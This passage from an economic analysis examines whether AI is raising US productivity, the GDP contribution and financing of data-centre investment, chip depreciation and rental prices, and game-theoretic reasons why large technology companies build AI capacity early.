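| 1990–2000 | 4.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
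| 2000–2007 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | −0.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.6% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

TFP has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, but it slowed in 2025 while AI use was spreading quickly.

TFP also rises when firms work the same people and machines harder. A bakery that runs its ovens for twelve hours a day instead of ten bakes more bread per oven without better technology. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, a regional branch of the US central bank, subtracts an estimate of this effect. CSIS reports that the bank's adjusted TFP grew by just 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026. The August update of the bank's *Total Factor Productivity* shows that ordinary TFP grew by 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026, while adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%.

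The adjusted series is noisy. Its annualised growth fell from 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.19% in the second quarter of 2026, although American technology did not get worse in those months. The update also came too early to include the strong third quarter.

The picture is a little better over a longer period. Output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% between 2005 and 2022, according to *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026). More capital per hour and more intensive use of it contributed 1.3 points of the 2.5, nearly double their earlier contribution. TFP contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5, so better technology explains at most about a fifth of the acceleration. TFP grew by 2% a year during the computer boom of 1996–2004.

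### AI or slow hiring?

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the best-known optimist, has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on how much productivity will grow this decade (Marketplace, 2025). Optimists see the faster productivity growth since 2022 as the start of an AI-driven rise. If firms are now building know-how that statistics do not count, the true rise is larger than the official one.

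A statistical model offers them some support. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) divides the past into periods of fast and slow growth and estimates which kind the economy is in. The estimated chance that it was in a fast period at the end of 2025 was 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on adjusted TFP.

CSIS attributes the productivity gains to the labour market instead. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let hours shrink as demand recovered. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew at about the same pace as before. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth sped up.

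Labour-saving AI would also produce steady output from fewer hours, so the national totals cannot separate the two explanations. CSIS's comparison of industries is stronger evidence for the surplus-staff explanation. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus staff, and none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where it slowed most. But CSIS's detailed productivity data stop in 2024, before AI agents could do much. Firms can also release surplus staff only once, so the surplus-staff explanation weakens with every further year of fast productivity growth.

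The timing counts against AI as the original cause. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, Chad Syverson dates the acceleration to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. AI investment was then still small, while workers were changing jobs and people were starting businesses at an unusual rate. Carollo and colleagues report that economists at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that the acceleration probably has causes older than generative AI. AI could have begun to contribute since then.

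Some of the measured growth may not be real. *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears*, from The Productivity Institute, warns that benchmark data leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If official data miss a growing number of hours worked, they overstate productivity growth. Missing an extra 0.2% of hours each year would account for as much as the entire rise in TFP growth that Li finds.

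The newest data fit both explanations. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at 4.9% with no increase in hours worked, which looks like a boom. Over the full year, however, output grew by 2.6%, no faster than its average since 2019, and hours grew by only 0.2%.

In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its forecasts for the first time. CSIS calculates that federal borrowing would be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years if the acceleration in productivity proved temporary.

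### Building data centres and using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away. The AI that runs there may raise other firms' output per hour, but only later.

Imports reduce the immediate boost to GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, of which $60 million goes on servers assembled in Mexico and $40 million on American builders and engineers. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $60 million of imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

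Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports from the contribution of computer and software investment to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, this investment added over one percentage point to annualised growth before imports were subtracted and about 0.3 points afterwards. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it averaged about 20% of growth over the nine months. The widely quoted figure of 92% for the first half of the year does not subtract imports.

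Some of this investment would have happened without AI, so the Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* counts only the excess over the usual level. AI-related investment added 0.76 percentage points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019. If a third of the excess was spent on imports, the net boost to growth was under a quarter of a point.

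The boom has grown since then. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annualised rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, though chip imports again held back economic growth.

AI equipment raises capital per hour worked once it is running. The increase is small so far because the country already has so many buildings and machines. Capital of all kinds grew by 2.7% in 2025, compared with 2.4% a year from 2007 to 2019. With capital's share of income at about 0.4, the extra 0.3 percentage points would add roughly 0.1 points a year to productivity growth.

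The effect of using AI is harder to isolate because the national accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Their baseline model links AI to higher productivity in the industries that use it, but only rough limits are available for the effect on the whole economy.

| Effect | Points a year | Adds to |
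|---|---|---|
| Computer and software investment, 2025, after imports | 0.2–0.6 | GDP growth |
| AI-related investment above its usual level, early 2025, before imports | 0.35 | GDP growth |
| Faster growth of all capital, 2025 | about 0.1 | Productivity growth |
| Faster TFP growth since 2023, from all causes | 0.2 | Productivity growth |
| Gain that executives credit to AI | about 0.1 | Productivity growth |

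### Have the heaviest users sped up?

If AI were already raising national productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. The clearest evidence of this comes from *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026). Between late 2023 and mid-2025, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher.

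AI cannot account for most of that link. In official data, the share of businesses using AI rose by about 13 points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. At the same ratio, that rise would have added 2.6 points to national productivity growth, roughly all the growth there was. A more likely explanation is that fast-growing industries such as software adopt AI early. Differences in AI use also explain only about 3% of the variation across industries in how much their contribution to national growth changed.

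Other comparisons find even less. Li found that professional services contributed more to growth in 2024–2025 than before the pandemic, but the other three sectors that use AI most (information, finance and education) did not. Syverson found a positive link between AI use and faster growth, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The link is weak largely because retail sped up a lot while using little AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against dropping inconvenient data when there are so few sectors.

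The gains are also narrow. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to growth since 2022 and found that the weakest, which produce 64% of output, added nothing on net. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. By contrast, the factory productivity surge of the 1920s reached 13 of 14 major industry groups.

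The information sector, which includes software publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is the strongest candidate for an early AI effect. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to mid-2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's growth has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010. It employs only 1.8% of workers but accounts for about 7% of national output. If AI caused all of the 6-point increase over the sector's average growth, it would be adding about 0.4 percentage points to national productivity growth.

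One year of fast growth in the information sector is a short record, and it is probably better evidence that companies are selling AI than that their customers are gaining from it. Data centres produce a great deal with few staff, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker almost automatically.

### Outside the United States

Chatbots reached most rich countries at about the same time, so a large effect from using them should appear in several countries' productivity figures. Capital Economics, commenting on the figures for the third quarter of 2025, found that American productivity was growing significantly faster than productivity in other developed economies. American firms are somewhat more likely to use AI, but nine in ten executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity. The American lead therefore probably has other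 causes, including slow hiring and strong demand.

The investment boom, however, is clearly visible abroad. Mexico and Vietnam supplied much of the surge in American server imports in 2025, and Carpinelli and colleagues report that Mexico's exports of AI-related goods now rival its traditional exports of car parts. Some of American technology companies' spending therefore raises Mexican GDP.

### How long it would take to tell

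The size of the quarterly swings gives a rough answer. The last four quarterly growth rates, about 1.8%, 0.3%, 2.1% and 4.9%, have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 1.9 points. Averaging more quarters shrinks this noise in proportion to the square root of their number. If extra growth has to be twice the remaining noise to count as real:

years needed ≈ (2 × 1.9 ÷ extra growth)² ÷ 4

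The table starts from the 1.5% annual productivity growth of 2007–2019. One extra percentage point a year takes (3.8 ÷ 1)², or about 14 quarters (3.6 years), to show in the statistics.

| Extra growth, points a year | Resulting growth | Example | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8% | Small effect | 40 |
| 0.7 | 2.2% | Pace since mid-2022 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 2.5% | Large ordinary technology | 4 |
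| 1.5 | 3.0% | US gain needed if AI revenue reaches $3 trillion, half of it American, and sellers keep half the benefit | 2 |
| 4.0 | 5.5% | Transformation | Under 1 |

These are rough minimums, because four quarters are too few to measure noise reliably and swings caused by recessions or hiring can last for years. By this estimate, the faster growth since mid-2022 would have to continue until about the end of 2029 to stand out clearly from growth in the 2010s.

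Even then, linking the extra growth to AI would take more evidence. The growth would have to come from output speeding up, as it did in the 1990s, rather than from hours slowing down. Adjusted TFP would also have to rise, and the industries that use AI most would have to pull ahead of similar ones that use it less. The computer boom took time to recognise. When the San Francisco Fed ran its model on data only up to 1997, about two years into the surge, the result was still uncertain.

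The gain AI's builders need should be easier to detect than a modest one. If AI raised American productivity growth to 3%, about two years of data could show that growth had risen. Three or four years of such growth, with TFP rising close to 2% a year as it did in 1996–2004, would be hard to attribute to the business cycle. An increase in growth of only 0.3 percentage points could go undetected in national statistics for decades.

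## What happens if the gains come later than the bills?

AI equipment loses value from the day a company installs it, whether or not anyone pays to use it. A builder can therefore be right about AI and still lose money if customers arrive a year or two late. Such a delay would be normal, since firms usually have to reorganise before a new technology raises their output.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a company borrows $100 at 10% a year to buy hardware that will last five years. By the break-even formula, the hardware has to earn $26 a year. If the first sales come a year late, the debt has grown to $110 and the hardware has only four years left, so it has to earn $35 a year. If sales start two years late, the debt is $121 and the hardware has to earn $49 a year for its remaining three years.

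The hardware's owner probably can't charge nearly twice the planned price after a delay, because by then the hardware competes with newer machines. If it earns the planned $26 a year once customers arrive, it recovers $76 of its $100 cost in present value after a one-year delay and $54 after a two-year delay. If it instead earns $13 a year for its first two years, it must earn about $38 a year for the other three to recover its cost.

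The same delay matters far less for an asset that lasts longer. The table shows what $100 of each asset must earn a year at a 10% cost of capital.

| Useful life | Sales on time | One year late | Two years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (chips, on a pessimistic view) | $40 | $63 | $133 |
| 5 years (chips, roughly as in company accounts) | $26 | $35 | $49 |
| 20 years (buildings) | $12 | $13 | $15 |
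| 40 years (railway track) | $10 | $11 | $12 |

The four largest builders plan to spend $730 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years, the yearly charge for that spending rises from $193 billion to $253 billion if the first year brings no gains, and to $355 billion if the first two years bring none.

### How long chips keep earning

Hyperscalers spread the cost of servers over five to six years in their accounts. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, an article from the investment firm Research Affiliates, Brightman (2026) estimates that the economic life of AI chips is closer to three years. Chips rarely break, but the rent they earn falls as better chips appear, and Brightman calculates that in the fourth year it stops covering running costs, loss of value and a return to investors. With a three-year life, only about $215 billion of the $650 billion he expected hyperscalers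 to spend in 2026 would add to their stock of equipment, and the rest would replace old hardware.

His main evidence was the falling rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The rent fell from nearly $8 an hour at its 2024 peak to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. The last figure covers only the spot market, where customers rent at short notice without a contract.

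Rents have since gone up:

- The H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September 2026, 22% more than a month before, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report. Buyers could not get enough of the newest chips and turned to older ones.
- In mid-October, customers paid $2.74 an hour in actual deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, as EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports.
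- By late November an index from the data company Silicon Data stood at about $3.11, nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which relays a Yahoo Finance report.

As a rough calculation, suppose an H100 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and the building, and loses a fifth of that value, or $8,000, each year. In its fourth year the owner also needs $1,280, an 8% return on the $16,000 not yet written off. Running the chip costs about $2,600 a year, based on estimates for newer chips. If customers rent it 60% of the time, as Brightman assumes, the rent must be about $2.26 an hour to cover all three. The chip therefore passes his test at $2.74 but falls far short at $1. Even at $1, it would still cover its running costs and stay in use.

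Rising chip rents also weaken a claim by Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008. He says technology companies assume overly long chip lives and will understate their costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. A chip that rents for more than it did a year ago is not losing value as fast as he claims. But most H100s are less than four years old, so there is little evidence yet of what they will rent for at the ages his claim concerns.

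The shortage may not last, either. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply among sellers of Nvidia servers. The financial website ZeroHedge thinks rents have risen partly because lenders are advancing less money against chips, which forces buyers to rent instead. If supply catches up, old chips will probably lose the most value. Brightman points out that when a data centre cannot get more electricity, its owner has a reason to scrap old chips that still work, because newer ones would make better use of the power.

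The most optimistic estimate comes from Carpinelli and colleagues. A rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power and cooling. In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for such a rack ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. On those figures the rack repays its cost in about a year, even with some allowance for idle time and discounts. List prices have held up fairly well since then. The lowest list price in October 2025 was about $10.50 per chip per hour, and a chip of the same generation, the B200, rented for $9.52 in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

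Actual sales suggest a slower payback. Amazon spent $132 billion in 2025. If 65% went to its cloud division, as in late 2026, that was about $86 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the division's revenue was running about $52 billion a year higher than a year before. Even if all of that growth came from the 2025 equipment and cost nothing to serve, payback would take 20 months. Large customers get discounts for signing long contracts, and Amazon uses some of its computers itself. A payback of two or three years, before any fall in rents, seems more realistic than one year. That leaves some room for delay if the equipment lasts five years, but almost none if it lasts three.

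### Who owes the money

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that announced and planned American data centres would cost $8.2 trillion from 2026 to 2032. He starts from a campus that draws 200 megawatts of power. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power connection $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, or $8.2 billion in all. Plans for up to 200 gigawatts amount to a thousand such campuses. The country has about 50 gigawatts now and another 36 under construction, so much of this may never go up. (Barber reports a higher projection from the same economist, $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032.)

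Even the largest technology companies would struggle to pay for this from their own profits. Morgan Stanley expects hyperscalers' computing needs to require $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors supplying more than half. About $800 billion of the outside money would come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. Hyperscalers tend to buy the chips with their own money, while outsiders lend against the buildings and power equipment, often 70–80% of those assets' value.

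Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how such a deal divides the risk. The project costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the ownership to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint company borrowed $27 billion. Debt covers 90% of the cost, so a fall of more than 10% in the property's value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on four-year leases that it can renew until 2049. If it leaves at a renewal and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

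The lenders therefore depend more on Meta's ability to pay than on demand for AI. Meta's shareholders carry most of the risk that the site turns out not to be needed, although neither the future rent nor the guarantee yet appears on Meta's balance sheet. The arrangement costs Meta at least one percentage point in extra interest, or more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. The credit-rating agency Moody's counts $970 billion of lease commitments at the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

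Cash is already short at some of these companies. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for equipment, was minus $9.1 billion, according to Rijo. The figures differ because Alphabet pays suppliers the full price of equipment at once but deducts only part of that cost from each quarter's profit. Microsoft's cash flow beat forecasts in the same quarter. High infrastructure costs have pushed some of its rivals to raise more money from investors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026).

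AI developers have fewer other profits to fall back on. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in commitments and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, EconoTimes reports. Of the first sum, $70.7 billion is due by September 2027, which leaves about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. Anthropic's sales are now running at $81 billion a year. If computing took 60% of its sales, it would need to sell about $195 billion a year, 2.4 times its current pace. That looks easy given that its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but it could become impossible if sales flattened as OpenAI's did this autumn. The cloud companies that built the capacity would then hold contracts that Anthropic could not honour.

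Demand had grown by about 1,000% a year for two years, and Amodei said at a New York Times event in 2025 that this made the next year's growth almost impossible to forecast, as Carpinelli and colleagues report. The newspaper published the interview as *Anthropic C.E.O.: Massive A.I. Spending Could Haunt Some Companies*.

Suppose a developer with sales of $100 billion needs $1 of computing for every $2 it sells. It expects sales to triple next year and commits to $150 billion of computing. If the growth comes a year late and sales stay at $100 billion, it owes $50 billion more than it takes in, before paying staff. If it commits to only $50 billion and demand does triple, it has to turn away two thirds of its possible sales. Carpinelli and colleagues add that a developer short of capacity might have to slow its service or raise prices, and could lose customers to competitors for good. Ordering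 too much is still the more dangerous error because it can bankrupt a company, while ordering too little usually leaves it smaller.

### Railways and fibre-optic cable

Investors have misjudged the timing of large networks before. "It's very hard to get the timing right with these big buildouts," Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School. By his figures, the United States spent an average of 2.4% of GDP a year on building railways from 1865 to 1890, and 0.8% on telecommunications from 1996 to 2003. He expects AI to take 2.8% a year from 2025 to 2032.

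American railway companies often built lines before there were enough farms and towns to use them. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. Its failure set off a financial panic and a long depression. In the depression of the 1890s, courts took over railway companies that ran about a quarter of the country's track. Shareholders and bondholders lost heavily, but the trains kept running under reorganised companies, and farmers and manufacturers gained from cheap transport for decades.

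Fibre-optic cable followed a similar course. Brightman describes how each operator added capacity in the late 1990s to keep up with its rivals, and how prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest operators, filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Later owners bought much of the cable cheaply, and it went on to carry streamed video and cloud computing.

In both cases the asset outlived the company that paid for it, but that is less true of AI. Railway track lasts about 40 years, and engineers can raise the capacity of old fibre by changing the equipment at each end. If a builder that bought chips in 2026 went bankrupt in 2029, the new owner would get perhaps two more good years from them. The building and the power connection, about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, would last longer. But they may need expensive changes, because racks of new chips use over ten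 times as much power as ordinary racks and need liquid cooling.

Because AI chips have short lives, a glut of them would probably end sooner than the fibre glut of 2000 did. Surplus fibre was still holding prices down years later, but surplus chips from 2026 will mostly be gone by 2032. Companies that survived the glut could then charge higher prices.

### Whether high share prices can justify themselves

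In *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (2026), MIT economist Ricardo Caballero describes an economy in which investment pays off only if enough people believe it will. He relies on two effects of AI equipment. Because the equipment does workers' tasks, its return holds steady for a long time instead of falling. It also moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of what they have as they grow richer, and their extra savings lower the return that investors require.

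Suppose AI equipment earns 12% a year after depreciation, whether the economy has a little of it or a lot. Suppose also that investors require 14% when there is little and 9% when there is a lot. With little equipment, nobody wants to build more, because 12% is less than investors require. If the economy somehow acquired a lot, owners would be rich and savings plentiful, so 12% would be more than investors require. Either situation can last with the same technology.

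High share prices can carry the economy from one to the other. Caballero uses Tobin's q, the market value of equipment divided by what it costs to replace:

growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly companies respond to high valuations and δ is the yearly rate of wear. With ψ at 1 and wear of 10%, capital grows by 16% a year when q is 1.3 and shrinks by 10% a year when q is 1. Optimistic investors push q up, companies build, and savings eventually grow enough to justify the price investors paid. If investors lose confidence halfway, q drops, companies stop building, equipment wears out and the economy slides back to where it began, so the pessimists turn out to be right even though the technology never got worse.

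In the model, the good outcome disappears if equipment becomes obsolete too quickly, borrowing becomes too expensive, or government deficits are large. If AI is productive enough, the bad outcome disappears instead. Chip lifetimes and the extra interest on deals like Hyperion therefore affect the wider economy as well as the companies involved. Interest rates in the model stay fairly high early in the boom and fall sharply only near its end, so companies that buy short-lived chips now would pay the early rates and retire the chips before rates fell.

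Caballero calls this a possibility argument and does not claim that today's valuations follow it. The model assumes that workers save nothing and that investors face no explicit risk, so it cannot show how likely either outcome is. Recent prices show that confidence can fall while current demand rises. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly half between their October high and late November 2026, according to Sing Tao Daily, while rents for its older chips rose. If builders now cut their 2027 orders while rents are still high, that would look much like the crash in Caballero's model. Companies that pay for equipment from profits have less reason to react to share prices than those that must keep raising money.

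### The case that the boom will fail

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects a crash whatever investors believe. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that more than $5 trillion of data-centre investment over five years will not pay off. He exempts specialised tools, such as those for predicting the shapes of proteins, because they need much less computing. His objection is to general language models, and he gives four reasons:

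- Customers will not pay enough for them, Chinese competition will push prices down, and the cost of running the models is rising faster than revenue.
- Companies will have to borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
- Shortages of workers, power connections and electrical equipment will stretch the time to build a large data centre from about two years to seven or more.
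- Bigger models are bringing smaller improvements and will always make too many errors for important work.

The claim that scaling had nearly run its course was wrong. The Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons both show fast gains in 2026, though errors remain common.

His argument about revenue has only partly held up. Anthropic's sales have grown far faster than he allowed for and exceed the cost of serving its customers. But OpenAI still makes large losses, and the industry's sales remain well below what it needs to earn on its equipment.

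Construction delays have already affected Microsoft, whose outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity this year. Such delays can help or hurt investors. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a shortage of new data centres would raise the value of existing ones, while lenders to unfinished projects could go unpaid. For the owner of a half-built site, a late power connection has the same effect as late customers, because interest accumulates while the site earns nothing.

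Storm also points to share prices. The price of the S&P 500 index divided by its companies' average profits over ten years rose above 40 in November 2025. This ratio has passed 30 only six times since 1871, and large falls followed the first five, including 89% for the Dow Jones index after 1929 and 49% for the S&P 500 after 1999. Five cases are a small sample, and three of them came after 2016. The ratio is also a poor guide to when prices will fall, since it had already been above 30 for nearly two years when Storm wrote.

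His warning about debt is the hardest to dismiss, because it could prove right even if AI meets expectations. A lender who made a five-year loan against chips bought in 2026 needs those chips to keep earning until 2031. The rise in H100 rents is limited evidence that they will, because it covers only one year, when the newest chips were scarce.

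## Why do the largest technology companies build before the returns arrive?

Equipment that sits idle for its first two years and then earns what its owner planned recovers only about half of its cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could reduce that risk by waiting until demand for AI is clearer, but they spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Economic theories differ on whether an established company should build early.

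### What waiting is worth

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats the chance to invest later as valuable. Suppose a data centre costs $100 and the company cannot recover the money once it has built. In a year it will learn whether the data centre is worth $180 or $60, with equal probability. The average is $120, so building today has an expected profit of $20. If the company waits, it builds only in the good case, where it makes $80, so its expected profit is $40, or about $36 after discounting one year at 10%. Waiting is worth $16 more, even though building today is profitable.

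A rival can eliminate the advantage of waiting. Suppose a competitor has a 45% chance of taking the market during the year, and building today would prevent it. The value of waiting then drops from $36 to $20, the same as the value of building today.

Building first can also bring lasting gains. Sites with a power connection are scarce, and customers who have built their software around one supplier may stay with it. But competition to be first tends to erase these gains. If being first is worth $30 more than being second, each company will accept up to $30 of extra cost to build slightly before the other. Construction moves earlier until the extra cost of building too soon cancels the $30 gain.

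### Does an incumbent gain less or lose more?

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a company with existing profits has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a search engine makes $300 a year and an AI product that answers questions directly would make $400. The search engine's owner would gain only $100 from the new product, because it would replace the old one, while a newcomer would gain the full $400.

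Alphabet's investors worry about this kind of replacement. Google's search revenue grew by 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after the results, amid fears that AI was eating into the search business.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that Arrow's comparison assumes the old profits are safe. Suppose a newcomer launches the AI product first. Competition lowers prices, so the search company's profit falls to $100 and the newcomer makes $200. The search company would pay up to $300 a year to be first, the difference between the $400 it would earn alone and the $100 it would earn otherwise, while the newcomer would pay only $200. The incumbent would pay more because one company alone earns more than two competitors do together.

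Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the bigger spender being sure to win. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when nobody knows when a breakthrough will come, an incumbent may still invest less than a challenger, because it keeps earning its old profits until then. Arrow's argument therefore fits an incumbent that faces no immediate threat, while Gilbert and Newbery's fits one whose rival is ready to launch. Google has faced such a rival since ChatGPT appeared.

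Several companies competing for one prize can together spend too much, as Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 for winner-take-all research races. Suppose the prize is $400 and each company pays $100 for an equal chance of winning it. With three companies, each expects $133 for its $100, so a fourth can join and still expect to break even. The four then spend $400 in total, as much as the prize is worth, although one company might have been enough. Wachter and Wachter think the AI buildout resembles such a race, since five companies are building for overlapping customers.

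### A game between two incumbents

A simple game combines these forces. Two established companies each decide whether to spend 100 on AI capacity before either knows whether AI will transform their markets. If it does, the transformation is worth 400 to a company that built alone, or 200 to each if both built. A company that stayed out while its rival built loses 300 of existing business. If AI doesn't transform their markets, any company that built loses its 100. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything.

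The table gives one company's expected result, where p is the chance of a transformation. The figures after the equals signs are for p = 40%.

| | Rival builds | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company builds | 200p − 100 = −20 | 400p − 100 = +60 |
| Company stays out | −300p = −120 | 0 |

Building is the better choice in both columns, so both companies build and each expects to lose 20. They could avoid the loss by agreeing not to build, but competition law generally forbids such agreements, and customers might lose a valuable technology.

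If its rival builds, a company does better by building when 200p − 100 exceeds −300p, which means the odds, p, are above 20%. If its rival stays out, the company does better by building when the odds are above 25%. If both build, they expect a profit only when the odds are above 50%. So between 25% and 50%, each company builds whatever the other does, even though both expect to lose money. Between 20% and 25%, each builds only if it expects the other to, so a belief about a rival's plans can be enough to start the race.

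A newcomer has no existing business to lose, so staying out costs it nothing. It needs odds above 50% to match a rival that builds. At 40%, a second incumbent would join the race and a newcomer would not. In general, a company should match a rival's building when:

chance of transformation > 100 ÷ (200 + existing business at risk)

With 100 of business at risk instead of 300, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

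Price competition lowers the builders' returns but does not stop them from building. Suppose a price war halves the total prize from 400 to 200 when both companies build. Each then expects 100p − 100, which is a loss unless the transformation is certain. But a company that stays out still expects to lose 300p, so each builds once p exceeds 25%.

### Small, slow and transformative effects

If AI changes the companies' markets only slightly, they have no reason to race. Suppose AI is certain to bring a change one tenth as large as the one in the game, so the prize is 40 and the business at risk is 30. Building costs 100 and earns at most 40, so a company that builds loses at least 60, while one that stays out loses at most 30. Neither company should build, even if the other does.

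A large but slow effect makes waiting valuable. Suppose the prize is still 400 but arrives, if at all, in five years, when equipment bought today will have worn out. By then everyone will know whether the transformation is coming. If both companies wait and it is coming, they can build then and make 100 each, worth 62 today at a 10% discount rate. If both build now, they have to buy the equipment again in five years, so each ends up 100 worse off than if both had waited.

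Building now makes sense in this case only if the early start brings an advantage that outlasts the equipment. If it secured the whole market and shut out any company that waited, a company should build now at odds above 40% when its rival builds early, but only at odds above 81% when its rival waits. Power connections and buildings do outlast the equipment, and some customers stay. A lead in AI models is less secure, because customers can switch and rivals release free models.

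| AI's effect on the companies' markets | Odds needed to build if the rival builds | Odds needed to build if the rival does not | Odds at which building now pays both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, certain | Never worth it | Never worth it | Never |
| Large, five years away, early lead lasts | 40% | 81% | Never |
| Transformative, soon | 20% | 25% | 50% |

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey put the chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14%. At that chance, neither company in the game should build. Staying out while the rival builds costs 42, and joining it costs 72. Joining would make sense only if a company feared losing more than 514 of existing business, instead of 300. The survey's scenario differs from a transformation of these companies' markets, and a less dramatic advance could threaten a search engine. Still, companies that build on this scale must think a transformation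 more likely than the economists do, fear larger losses, or expect the capacity to earn money even without a transformation.

### What executives have said

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that in a transition like this one "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that if Alphabet built too much, it could use the equipment elsewhere in the company (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Transcript*, 2024). Alphabet was then spending $13 billion a quarter. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so if it had misjudged demand, it would now have about four times as much surplus to absorb.

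Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a similar case in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) to arrive in five years when it is possible in three (Fortune, 2025).

Zuckerberg's comparison implies a minimum for what Meta would lose by building too little. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives early. Overbuilding would waste $200 billion in the other 75% of cases, an expected waste of $150 billion. Building too little would then be the greater risk only if missing out cost Meta more than $600 billion. If the chance is 10%, the loss must exceed $1.8 trillion. He gave neither the odds nor the loss, so outsiders cannot check whether his conclusion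 follows.

A month later he told investors that Meta should build early enough to be ready for the most optimistic forecasts. If superintelligence took longer, the company would use the extra computing for its existing apps and advertising, and at worst it would build more slowly for a while, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Investors were uneasy about the plan, and Meta's shares plunged, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

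Statements like these are weak evidence about motives, because the executives are defending their budgets and a manager who simply wanted to run a larger company would give the same reasons. But the executives describe something close to the game, in which losing the existing business is worse than wasting money on capacity. Wang and Chen also consider hyperscalers' spending partly defensive, but add that it can still destroy value.

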